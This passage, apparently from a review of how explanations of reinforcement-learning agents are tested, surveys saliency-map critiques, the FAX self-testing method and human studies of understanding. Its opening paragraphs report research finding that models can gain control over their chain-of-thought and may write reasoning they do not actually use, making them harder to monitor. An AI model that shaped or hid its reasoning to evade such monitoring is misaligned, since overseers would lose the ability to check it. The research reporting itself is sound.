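Wang and colleagues also measured how well models can control the content of their reasoning when asked to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, had found little such control and described this as reassuring. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase it. Cheng adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a great deal of control, which nobody had noticed because no test for it existed when the model came out.

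Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, and neither shows that a particular explanation is false. Based on the two together, the researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute similarly reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

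A robot that no longer needs the arithmetic to choose its route may stop writing it down, and a reader can then at least tell that something is missing. But the robot may also keep writing the same correct sum after choosing its route without using it, and a reader would not notice the change.

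## Testing whether an explanation is accurate

The sign at the fork reads 0.7, and the delivery robot takes the long route. Somebody explains that it did so because the reading was high. Anyone who has the robot can test this explanation in three steps:

1. Work out what the explanation implies about a changed situation. Here, the robot should take the short route if the sign reads 0.2.
2. Make that change and no other.
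3. Run the policy and see what it does.

This is an *intervention test*. The policy's action settles the result, however plausible the explanation sounds. But the prediction has to be able to fail. Changing the sign to 0.8 would be a poor test, because a robot that always takes the long route would also pass. Changing it to 0.2 is better, though a robot with a switching point of 0.3, rather than the true 0.4, would also pass. No change to the sign can distinguish robot A, which weighs the routes, from robot B, which doesn't, so these tests check behavioural faithfulness but not the mechanism.

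Some other tests are easier to pass with a wrong explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a test of whether a network's internal state can be reconstructed from a sentence describing it. The sentence has to identify the state, but it doesn't have to be right about what the state does. For the robot, "the state that occurs when the sign reads 0.7, and that makes the robot slow down" could pass because its first half identifies the state, even if the robot never slows down.

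### Claims based on saliency maps

By 2019, many researchers were using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output, to explain how agents play Atari games. Akanksha Atrey and colleagues, in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how many of these explanations anyone had tested. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

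Atrey and colleagues proposed that a claim should state which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results. They tested three such claims of their own, using versions of Atari games in which they could set the position of every object. Many saliency methods blur part of the screen, which can produce an image the game would never show. Moving an object within the game avoids this problem.

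| Claim | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Breakout agent has learned to aim the ball at tunnels through the wall of bricks | Move the bricks sideways | The tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right |
| An Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Freeze, reset, randomise or count down the displayed score | The agent's rewards changed by varying amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed |
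| An Amidar agent notices nearby enemies and so avoids them | Move enemies closer or further away | The enemies' saliency hardly changed |

The clearest result comes from the displayed score in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Changing the score at random often made the agent die early, so the agent depended on it somehow. But the saliency maps looked much the same whether the agent played well or badly, so nobody could have used them to work out how the score affected the agent's play.

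The other two tests are less direct, because they compared saliency maps with one another. For example, Atrey and colleagues didn't count how often the Breakout agent hit the ball towards a tunnel, and it might aim at tunnels on one side only. Their result shows that a bright tunnel on the map is poor evidence that the agent generally aims at tunnels, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks this habit. The researchers called saliency maps "exploratory" for this reason. The maps can suggest what an agent might be doing, but somebody then has to test the suggestion by experiment.

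### Later tests of the maps

Later experiments have shown more precisely where the maps go wrong. Huber and colleagues compared five ways of making maps for agents that play four Atari games. In one check, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change a great deal. Most did, but maps made by the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues changed much less when only the output layer was random. That method counts changes in the scores of all the actions. Counting only changes in the chosen action's score largely solved the problem.

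In another check, the researchers hid the whole screen and uncovered it a little at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranked as most important. If the ranking is right, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. No method did well in every version of this check. When the researchers hid the screen with random noise, maps of random pixels beat all the methods in two of the four games. SARFA, which had done well when the screen was hidden in black, improved again once they also used noise to make its maps. A map's accuracy therefore depended partly on how the researchers hid pixels.

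A saliency map can also highlight the right objects and still give the wrong idea of how the agent uses them. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent whose readable rules showed that it relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The researchers confirmed this by making the opponent invisible, which lowered the agent's performance. Saliency maps for ordinary deep networks had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested that those agents were playing for the right reasons.

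In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested deep networks on a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Agents that had averaged 16.0 points in the normal game fell to −12.6, while the scores of a few human players barely changed, from −13.7 to −12.2. Agents trained on the altered game from the start reached 18.1, so the change hadn't made the game too hard. The original agents did badly because they had learned to watch the opponent.

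Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this to 15 games, most of them altered to be easier. People's scores rose in 13 of the games, but even IMPALA, one of the agents that coped best, lost more than half its performance in 10. A lower score shows that the agent relied on something the researchers had changed, but it doesn't always show what. The altered Pong is more informative because the researchers changed one specific thing they already suspected the agent relied on.

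Saliency maps are still useful alongside such experiments. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency for each object, compare agents trained under different conditions, and check the differences against the agents' behavior. They say saliency alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature.

A more basic problem, according to Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, is that nobody knows the true reasons for a deep network's decisions, so an explanation of them can be "plausible, confident, and wrong". They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can trace how each part of the machine affects the screen. The software version reproduces 64 games exactly. Researchers could use it to test explanation methods on a complicated system whose workings they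 know completely. So far, Maier and colleagues have shown only that this is feasible, and a method that works on a console might still fail on a neural network.

### Faithful Agentic XAI

A language model can also run intervention tests on its own explanations. Some systems already use language models to choose explanation tools, such as saliency maps, and put the results into words, but the model may turn an unreliable result into a confident sentence. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduced FAX, a method that tests these sentences before anyone reads them.

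They tried it on agents that play Crafter, a game like a two-dimensional Minecraft, where the player collects materials, makes tools and deals with monsters. They trained three policies with different rewards. *Diamond Seeker* earns extra reward for progress towards finding diamonds, *Item Hoarder* earns it for carrying more items, and *Pacifist* loses points for attacking monsters. Their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, has 41 scenarios, each made up of a policy, a situation and a question. Ten are "why" questions, 11 are "what if" questions, 10 are about when the agent would do something, and 10 are about its plans. For example, one question is why the agent makes a pickaxe instead of a sword, and another is when it will sleep.

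FAX has four tools. One computes Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs, and one uses HIGHLIGHTS to pick out important moments of the game. Both can be wrong about what drives the policy. The other two tools run the policy itself. One edits the situation and reports what the policy then does. The other searches for an edit that changes the decision and accepts it only if the policy really does act differently. FAX uses them as follows:

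1. The language model chooses tools, runs them and drafts an answer.
2. It splits the draft into separate claims, such as "the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron".
3. It checks what each claim is based on. A claim needs testing if it rests only on the less reliable tools or on the model's general knowledge.
4. It plans up to three tests for each of these claims, using only the two tools that run the policy. For the pickaxe, it could remove the iron from the situation.
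5. It runs the tests and labels each claim as refuted, corroborated or inconclusive. If the agent makes the pickaxe even when there is no iron, that counts against the claim.
6. It writes the final answer. Corroborated claims can stay, while the model removes or rewrites refuted ones. It leaves out inconclusive claims or marks them as uncertain.

The fifth step can reject a true claim. If either of two identical signs is enough to send the robot down the long route, changing only one doesn't change the route, so the language model has to propose changing both.

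### From 0.20 to 0.46

To score an explanation, Kim and colleagues gave it to another copy of the language model, the evaluator. The evaluator writes five predictions, each consisting of a claim from the explanation, an edit to the situation that would test it, and the action the policy should then take. A program makes the edits and runs the policy. The score is the share of correct predictions:

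score = (1/5) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[π(s<sub>i</sub>) = a<sub>i</sub>]

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the situation after the i-th edit, a<sub>i</sub> is the predicted action, and π(s<sub>i</sub>) is the action the policy actually takes. The evaluator also rated how fluent each explanation was and how informative it was, meaning how much it would help a reader make predictions, correct or not.

| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
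|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the tests | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The language model without tools wrote almost perfect prose and gave readers plenty to base predictions on, but most of their predictions were wrong. Giving it tools hardly helped, even though they included the one that edits the situation and runs the policy. Testing specific claims was what made the predictions more accurate. FAX scored highest on "why" questions (0.54) and lowest on questions about when the agent would do something (0.35).

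The comparison with general reflection shows that rewriting alone didn't produce the improvement. Kim and colleagues asked the model to consider what to keep, revise or remove from the same drafts, without running any tests. The resulting explanations were no more faithful than the drafts. When the evaluator scored both versions in the same session, FAX scored 0.22 higher on average and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. However, the tests increased the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) FAX processed per question from 14,900 to about 38,700.

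### What the score measures

A score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements in FAX's explanations were true, because an evaluator can misapply a true statement and make a wrong prediction. For example, someone told that the robot weighs 4 steps saved against a 10-point slip could still get the arithmetic wrong at p = 0.5. A false statement can also lead to correct predictions. "It weighs the routes" is false of robot B, but an evaluator who believed it would still predict correctly.

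The score also depends on the evaluator and the predictions it writes. When it scored the same FAX explanations in a second session, it wrote different predictions and the average score was 0.40. With a smaller language model as the evaluator, the average was 0.28. FAX still ranked first with the smaller model, ahead of the raw tool output at 0.17, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores. However, both evaluators belong to the same family of models.

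The tests also depend on the content of each explanation, so some explanations can score well more easily than others. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) separates *precision* (whether the predictions people draw from an explanation are correct) from *generality* (how far the explanation lets them predict other cases). "The robot takes the long route when the sign reads 0.7" is perfectly precise but covers only one of 101 readings. Kim and colleagues' score measures precision. Their informativeness rating is meant to catch explanations that include too little, but it is only a language model's judgment.

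This could favour FAX in particular. Its final answer can report edits that it has already tried, so an evaluator that repeats one of them can copy the right answer from the explanation. In a separate experiment on tables of data, Kim and colleagues gave such copied edits only 30% of the normal weight, but they don't describe a similar correction for Crafter. They acknowledge that simple, already tested claims may be easier to score well on, and that they didn't compare FAX with an agent that could run the policy just as often without testing particular claims. Testing every explanation on the same fixed set of situations would make the comparison fairer.

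### When the evaluator already knows the task

The experiment on tables of data shows another way a score can mislead. Kim and colleagues explained programs that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk from a person's records. The evaluator had to predict whether a change to the record would raise or lower the program's estimate, so guessing at random would score about 0.5. The language model without tools had never examined the programs, yet it got the best score, 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX. Anyone who knows that high blood glucose is a sign of diabetes can guess how a reasonable program will use it.

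The researchers then removed the most important item, such as glucose, from each set of records and retrained the programs. FAX scored 0.71 on the retrained programs. The language model without tools dropped to 0.60 in the paper's tables, or 0.68 in its text, mainly because it did much worse on reoffending. The drop fits the idea that the model had been relying on general knowledge, but the evidence is mixed, since its score for diabetes went up.

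In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with programs that classify text, for example by working out a person's profession from a short biography. They asked language models to predict the programs' answers. On several sets of texts, the models scored above 0.7 when they knew only the names of the categories, without an explanation or examples. The program had got half the test cases wrong, so a model that always gave the correct category would have scored 0.5. A model that scored 0.7 must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the program's mistakes. Including extra mistakes in the test therefore didn't remove the advantage of knowing the task.

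Adding explanations usually changed the predictions very little, whatever their quality. For one group of medical professions, an explanation that listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" as signs of a dentist scored the same as one that listed words such as "professor" and "scholarship" as signs of someone who wasn't. Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Replacing the category names with labels like "Class 1" made guessing harder, but then the best-scoring explanation just revealed which name belonged to which label. Poché and colleagues recommend using new or difficult tasks and including more of the program's mistakes. They tested fairly small language models that didn't write out their reasoning, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

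The same thing can happen with a policy. An evaluator who knows the rewards at the fork can work out that a sensible robot switches routes at 0.4, and will predict the well-trained robot perfectly without reading any explanation of it. The badly trained robot wastes 5 steps on the long route and switches at 0.9, so that guess is wrong at every reading from 0.4 up to 0.9. Only those readings can test whether an explanation describes this particular robot. Kim and colleagues' three Crafter policies serve the same purpose, because knowing how people usually play the game doesn't help much in predicting a player that avoids attacking monsters.

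## Testing whether people understand the agent better

An explanation can pass every intervention test and still mean nothing to the person reading it. Researchers therefore also need to test explanations on people, but most don't. Milani and colleagues found studies with people in only 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed, and Saulières found them in 55 of 238.

### What a study can measure

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many of the existing studies measure the wrong thing. Researchers often ask people how satisfied or confident an explanation makes them feel. The ratings can depend on who takes part and on the wording of the questions, and they don't show whether anyone can use the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend tasks that have a right answer. For the delivery robot, the main options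 would look like this:

| What people do | Example question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Which route will it take when the sign reads 0.5? | Often easy to guess |
| Identify the goal | Does it lose points for slipping, or only for steps? | Needs several agents trained with different rewards |
| Say what would change the action | Which reading would send it down the other route? | Some explanations contain the answer |
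| Choose the better agent | Which of these two robots earns more? | People can judge skill without knowing the reasons for it |
| Find a fault | What is wrong with the robot that accepts an 80% chance of slipping? | Researchers need an agent with a known fault |
| Rate their own understanding | How well do you understand the robot, from 1 to 5? | People can be wrong about this |

The task people are given limits what an explanation may contain. If they have to predict the agent's next action, the explanation can't mention that action, even though a user might want to know it. Predicting single actions also reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of them to reach a goal.

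Gyevnar and Towers would keep the ratings as a supplement, because comparing people's confidence with their accuracy shows whether an explanation makes them sure of things that are false. Such an explanation could leave them worse off than having none. They also want every study to include a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing. Their paper contains no experiment. Rachum and colleagues also suggest using objective tests with people to compare explanations as different as maps, tables and text.

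### Guessing an agent's goal

Later in 2025, Towers put one of these tasks into practice. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
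- **Survive:** half a point for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step alive.

One hundred people saw moments from the game, each with an explanation of what one of the agents was doing, and were asked which of the four goals that agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

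| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Clip of the agent in a similar moment from its training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map made by SARFA | 22.5% |

People did better than guessing on all four goals only with the clips, and their accuracy varied by goal. They recognised the agent that hunted energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the agent that ate dots only 40.5%. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunted energy pills and ghosts slightly more often (46 times) than they identified it correctly (41 times). Some of the 69.3% may therefore come from a general tendency to answer "energy pills and ghosts".

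With the reward forecasts, people were 50.5% accurate at identifying the agent whose goal was to lose a life. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%.

The sentence about the next action seemed to help only with the survival agent, which people identified 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, so they would have got about 36% of the survival questions right even if the sentence hadn't helped. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive.

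The saliency maps consistently misled people. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent's goal was to die, people most often answered that it was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues point out that a saliency map can help only if the objects people consider important for a goal are also the ones the network relies on.

This comparison favours methods that describe what happens over time, because the question is about the agent's goals. Towers helped develop two such methods, the clips and the reward forecasts. SARFA was designed to explain single moves, and chess players solved more puzzles with its maps than without them. The clips also barely explain the agent's behaviour. They show it playing and leave the viewer to work out why it acts as it does, as anyone could do by watching a whole game.

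### Confident and wrong

After each answer, people rated how confident they were in it. After each set of four, they rated how well that kind of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Answers given with confidence | Share of those that were correct | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
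| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The second column combines "confident" and "very confident". Across all four kinds of explanation, people felt confident about 54% of their answers, and 38% of those confident answers were correct. Confidence was a useful guide only with the clips. With the sentence about the next action, people were right in 20.8% of the answers they felt *very* confident about, although there were only 48 of these.

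The ratings of understanding were also a poor guide to accuracy. People rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the clips, though it barely helped them. They gave the lowest rating to the reward forecasts, which produced the second-highest accuracy. People may have rated how easy a sentence such as "the agent will move left" was to understand, rather than what it told them about the goal.

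*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found a similar mismatch in a study where explanations did help. People scored better with explanations they could act on, but they gave no higher ratings than people who got empty explanations or none, so ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, each kind of explanation was tested with only four questions, and the later part of the survey had no attention checks. The agents also sometimes played in ways that served their goals poorly. These problems may have lowered the scores, but they don't explain why people felt so sure of wrong answers.

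### Describing an agent and predicting it

In an earlier experiment, people became better at describing an agent but not generally better at predicting what it would do. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a simple strategy game in which the agent has to attack one of four areas of the map. They divided 124 people with no training in AI into four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both, or neither. The reward bars used reward decomposition to show how many points of each type the agent expected from each possible attack.

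For each of 14 decisions, the participants predicted which area the agent would attack before seeing its choice and the explanation. An explanation could therefore improve their predictions only by teaching them something that applied to later decisions. At the end, the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

People who had seen both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither. But no group's predictions showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions, and which explanation helped most depended on the situation. On three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. One participant without explanations correctly predicted an attack because the target had the lowest health of all the enemies, while some participants with both tried to take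 everything they had seen into account. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

The descriptions may have improved partly because participants repeated what the researchers had told them. Participants earned credit for writing that the agent maximises its score, and a little extra for mentioning its *future* score. The researchers had told those who saw the reward bars that the bars showed the AI's prediction of its future score.

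But eight participants noticed, without being told, that the agent expected large penalties for damaging its own side, even though it seemed never to attack its own side when it had another option. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit friendly units, and its value estimates still included the penalties for those accidents. All eight had seen the reward bars, though most people who saw the bars didn't mention the fault. This is a rare case of an explanation helping people without AI training find a real fault.

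### When the explanation contains the answer

Some studies report much larger benefits. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) presents a program that explains the behavior of teams of agents, such as search-and-rescue robots that each follow their own policy and see only their surroundings. The program combines the robots' records into a summary of which robots do each task and which tasks have to come first. It also answers questions about when robots do a task, why they don't, and what happens next.

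Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people and the answers on 21 others. Everyone used both the new method and an older one adapted from work on single agents. People got an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the older ones, which showed a separate flowchart for each robot. In the second study, people did significantly better with the new answers on all three types of question, and the gains were very large relative to how much they varied from person to person.

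A sample question suggests why. Participants read that after robot 2 checks the stairs, the team will rescue the victim and remove the obstacle, and may also fight the fire. They then select all the tasks that could follow the stair check, so a careful reader can copy the answer from the explanation. The older method lists only tasks that are certain to follow, so its readers would have had to guess about the fire. This is a good reason for a rescue team to prefer the new method, but the question mostly tests whether the explanation contains the right information rather than whether people understand the robots. The "why not" questions were more demanding, because people saw why a robot had failed on one map and had to predict whether it would succeed on another.

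Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) acknowledged the same problem in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In tests with 127 people on simulated motorway driving and 159 people on Ms. Pac-Man, participants had to work out which of two rewards an agent prioritised, for example driving fast or changing lanes. Reward bars improved their answers significantly in both settings. But the bars show how much the agent expects from each type of reward, which is close to what participants had to work out, so the researchers say the bars may have been "too suited" to the task.

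The reward forecasts in Towers and colleagues' study also described expected rewards, but only their amounts and timing. People had to work out whether a point came from a dot or a ghost. This may be why the forecasts helped much less than the bars.

Qian and colleagues asked their 50 participants to look up an action in a decision tree, which is an extreme case of a question the explanation already answers. To test understanding, researchers have to ask about something the explanation doesn't state, as Anderson and colleagues did when they asked for predictions.

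### The comparison group

A high score on a test of understanding is weak evidence that an explanation helped unless we know how well people would have done without it. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted what a Pac-Man agent would do next, and saliency maps helped them no more than plain screenshots of the game. Without the screenshots as a comparison, readers could have credited the maps with what people worked out from the game itself.

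Boggess and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their results show only that the new method beats the older one. The same is true of *RACCER* (2023), which compares two ways of showing people how a situation would have to change for the agent to act differently. People who saw the weaker kind predicted the agent's behaviour correctly 70.94% of the time, but nobody measured how often they would have been right without an explanation.

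That weaker kind had already helped people identify agents' strategies in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023). 81 people saw five moments of play from each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents and picked out the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Some also saw altered images meant to show a similar moment in which the agent would choose a different action. This group identified the strategies of 1.65 of the three agents on average, compared with 0.8 for the control group.

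The gain is probably real but may be exaggerated. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and later excluded seven from the group that saw the altered images, but none from the control group. One reason for excluding people was that they never looked at the altered images, which could not apply to the control group. Excluding careless participants from only one group makes that group look better.

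The altered images were also often wrong. When the researchers fed them to the agents, the agents chose the intended action only 46–59% of the time. People may have learned from them anyway, because an image that adds or removes a ghost draws attention to ghosts even if the agent wouldn't choose the intended action. But in another task, people who had seen the images did no better than the control group at choosing which of two agents should play for them, to score more points or to survive longer. They also weren't more satisfied with what they had seen.

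### What people already know

People who know a game can often predict an agent's decisions without an explanation. For four of the 14 decisions that Anderson and colleagues asked about, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations were right, so explanations could add little. For another, 77% of all participants were wrong. They expected the agent to attack a tank that was threatening a friendly unit, but it attacked an enemy fort elsewhere. Whether a study finds that explanations help therefore depends partly on how many of its questions are about behavior people already expect.

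*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) found no immediate benefit when 38 people, mostly experienced gamers, worked with an agent that explained what it was doing, but the study was too small to detect a medium-sized effect. The paper suggests that experienced players may coordinate well enough without simple explanations.

One way to remove this advantage is to disguise the task. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots. One was a taxi that avoided mud and favoured routes through recharging stations, but the screen showed the mud as yellow squares and the stations as green hexagons. The other could pick up a skateboard to lower the penalty for travelling. People watched the robots, practised with feedback, and then predicted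 whole routes in layouts they had not seen.

Narayan compared three ways of practising. One group only predicted routes, another also explained their reasoning, and the third corrected mistakes that earlier learners had often made. The groups' results didn't differ significantly. The choice of robot mattered much more, because the skateboarder's costs were so closely balanced that its best route was hard to work out. Narayan also suggests that explaining their reasoning or correcting mistakes helped people remember the policy a day later, but those differences weren't significant either, and only 30 people came back for the second test.

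The written reasons from the second and third groups may be more useful. Of the 25 people in those groups, 15 mostly reasoned about how much each feature added to or took from the robot's reward, while the others copied routes they had seen or restated the task. The 15 generally predicted the robots' behavior better than the others did. Teaching people to reason this way might help, but nobody assigned the 15 to do so, and they may have been better at such puzzles from the start.

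## Testing whether people learn to do the task better

A person can understand an agent and still be bad at its task. Anyone who knows that the badly trained delivery robot takes the short route until the sign reads 0.9 can predict its choices perfectly. But the robot wastes steps on the long route. When the sign reads 0.8, a person who doesn't waste those steps can expect a return of 12 from the long route, but only 8 from copying the robot and taking the short one. For AI to teach people something useful, they have to get better at the task itself.

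In 1988, Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning, which Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. A *weak* system, such as DeepCubeA, improves with data but explains nothing. A *strong* system also expresses what it has learned in symbols people can read, such as logical rules. An *ultra-strong* system must also teach people, so that their own performance measurably improves.

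To test for this, researchers compare two groups chosen at random from the same population:

E<sub>ex</sub>(D, H, M(E)) = τ<sub>ex</sub>(D, H<sub>2</sub>, M(E)) − τ<sub>h</sub>(D, H<sub>1</sub>, E)

D is the task, H is the population and E is a set of examples. Group H<sub>1</sub> studies only the examples. Group H<sub>2</sub> studies M(E), the explanation that machine M produces after learning from them. The two τ terms are the groups' average scores on new problems, which they solve without looking back at the study material. The explanation helped if the difference is positive and unlikely to be due to chance, while a negative difference means people would have done better with the examples alone.

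For the robot, one group might study ten past trips while the other reads that the short route saves 4 points and a slip loses 10. If the first group then picks the better route for 80% of new signs and the second for 95%, the explanation raised accuracy by 15 percentage points more than studying the trips did. Nobody can calculate this difference for the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, because that study had no comparison group.

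*Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2021) credits a 2018 study by Muggleton and colleagues with the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. People in that study classified new cases more accurately after seeing logical rules that a program had learned. A 2023 study by members of the same group reported a benefit in teaching people an algorithm. The programs in these studies all use inductive logic programming, so their rules are symbolic from the start. The experiments test whether people can learn from such rules, but not whether anyone could extract similar rules from a neural network.

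### Noughts and crosses in disguise

In 2021, Ai and colleagues tested whether explanations could also do harm. Their program, MIPlain, learned winning strategies for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) by playing. They first tried its explanations on British undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the amount of information seemed to overwhelm the pupils.

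The researchers then disguised the game. In the Island Game, two players take turns claiming nine territories spread over three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. The territories and winning combinations correspond to the squares and winning lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

MIPlain's rules rely on the idea of a *pair*, which is two of a player's own territories in a winning combination whose third territory is still free:

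- **To win in one move:** complete a winning combination.
- **To win in two moves:** make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- **To win in three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Your opponent has to block it, but you can then make two pairs at once.

Participants learned what a pair is, answered 15 questions, practised on nine and then answered 15 more. During practice, everyone found out which of two moves was right. Half also saw text and pictures based on MIPlain's rules, including why the other move was wrong. The main analysis covered 58 online participants whose first scores were close to average, with 29 in each group.

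The explanations helped on positions that can be won in two moves (p = 0.028), but made no clear difference on positions that can be won in one. The people who had seen explanations did worse afterwards on positions that can be won in three moves (p = 0.005).

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. With three kinds of position to compare, a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.017, and only the result showing harm meets that threshold. A smaller experiment with students couldn't settle the matter, because only two of the nine students in the main comparison had learned without explanations.

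Ai and colleagues also asked some participants to describe their strategy. Those who described it well usually chose the right move, but very few online participants could describe it well. Even participants who had seen the explanations gave only 2 answers out of 37 about two-move wins that met the researchers' standard for a good description. Nobody gave a good description of a three-move win.

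### The cognitive window

To explain these results, Ai and colleagues proposed that a rule helps people only if it falls within a *cognitive window*, which has two limits.

One limit concerns how hard the rule is to learn. The researchers treat learning as a search through all the rules a person might consider, and estimate the number of possibilities as

m<sup>n</sup> p<sup>(1+j)n</sup>

Here n is the number of clauses (separate statements) in the rule, m is the number of templates for a clause, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. MIPlain had 4 templates, 2 basic concepts (making a move and counting pairs) and at most 2 conditions per clause. That allows 1,024 possible rules with two clauses, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses. Ai and colleagues suggest that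 people faced with so many possibilities learn only part of the rule, and that learning part of a rule can be worse than learning none of it.

The other limit is how hard the rule is to use. Ai and colleagues count the symbols a person would have to keep track of while applying it, and compare the total with the effort of solving the problem directly. People applying the rule for winning in one move just look for a winning move, which they would do anyway. But counting pairs is a shortcut, because it saves them from working through the opponent's replies.

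The window fits the results partly because the researchers used the same results to set it. They based the limit on learning on the number of parts of the rule that people mentioned in their written answers, which was about two for the online participants and four for the students. A better test would measure the limit in one experiment and use it to predict which explanations do harm in another. The positions also differ in more than the length of their rules, since a three-move win requires more looking ahead with or without an explanation.

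If the idea is right, it is a problem for anyone hoping to learn from a strong agent, because the explanations most worth having are for problems people can't solve alone, and those explanations are likely to be the longest. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching a long rule in stages, so that people master each part before they need the next.

### LENS

The explanations in these experiments came from templates experts had written. LENS, a method Ai and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses language models to write the explanations instead. The researchers used it to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit.

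Each circuit has batteries, a light bulb and several gates, exactly one of which is broken. A gate passes current only if all the cables leading into it carry current. A person tests a circuit by supplying power at some point along it. The fault lies before that point if the bulb lights up, and after it if the bulb stays dark.

The best test splits the gates under suspicion as evenly as possible. With eight suspects, a test that separates them four and four always leaves four. A test that separates one from seven will usually leave seven. Ai and colleagues score each test by its *information gain*:

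H(q) = −q log<sub>2</sub> q − (1 − q) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − q)

Here q is the smaller group's share of the suspects. The even split scores 1, and the split of one and seven scores about 0.54.

LENS produces its explanations in four stages:

1. An inductive logic programming system called Hopper learns five short programs, each of which builds on the ones before. The first works out which gates send all their power through a given point, and the last picks the best test.
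2. Two language models trained on computer code describe the programs in plain English.
3. A third language model combines these descriptions into an explanation for people without technical training.
4. Three language models rate the explanations. The researchers then check the top quarter by hand and choose which to use.

The language models acting as judges preferred LENS's explanations to those of a single language model that had seen only the programs with meaningless names. They also preferred LENS's explanations to the experts' templates from the 2021 and 2023 studies, which they rated as less accessible and less educational.

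These ratings are weak evidence of quality. One explanation, from a model working without LENS, recommended counting the gates before and after each test point, which gives wrong answers in circuits that branch. The judges still scored it 8, 6 and 9.

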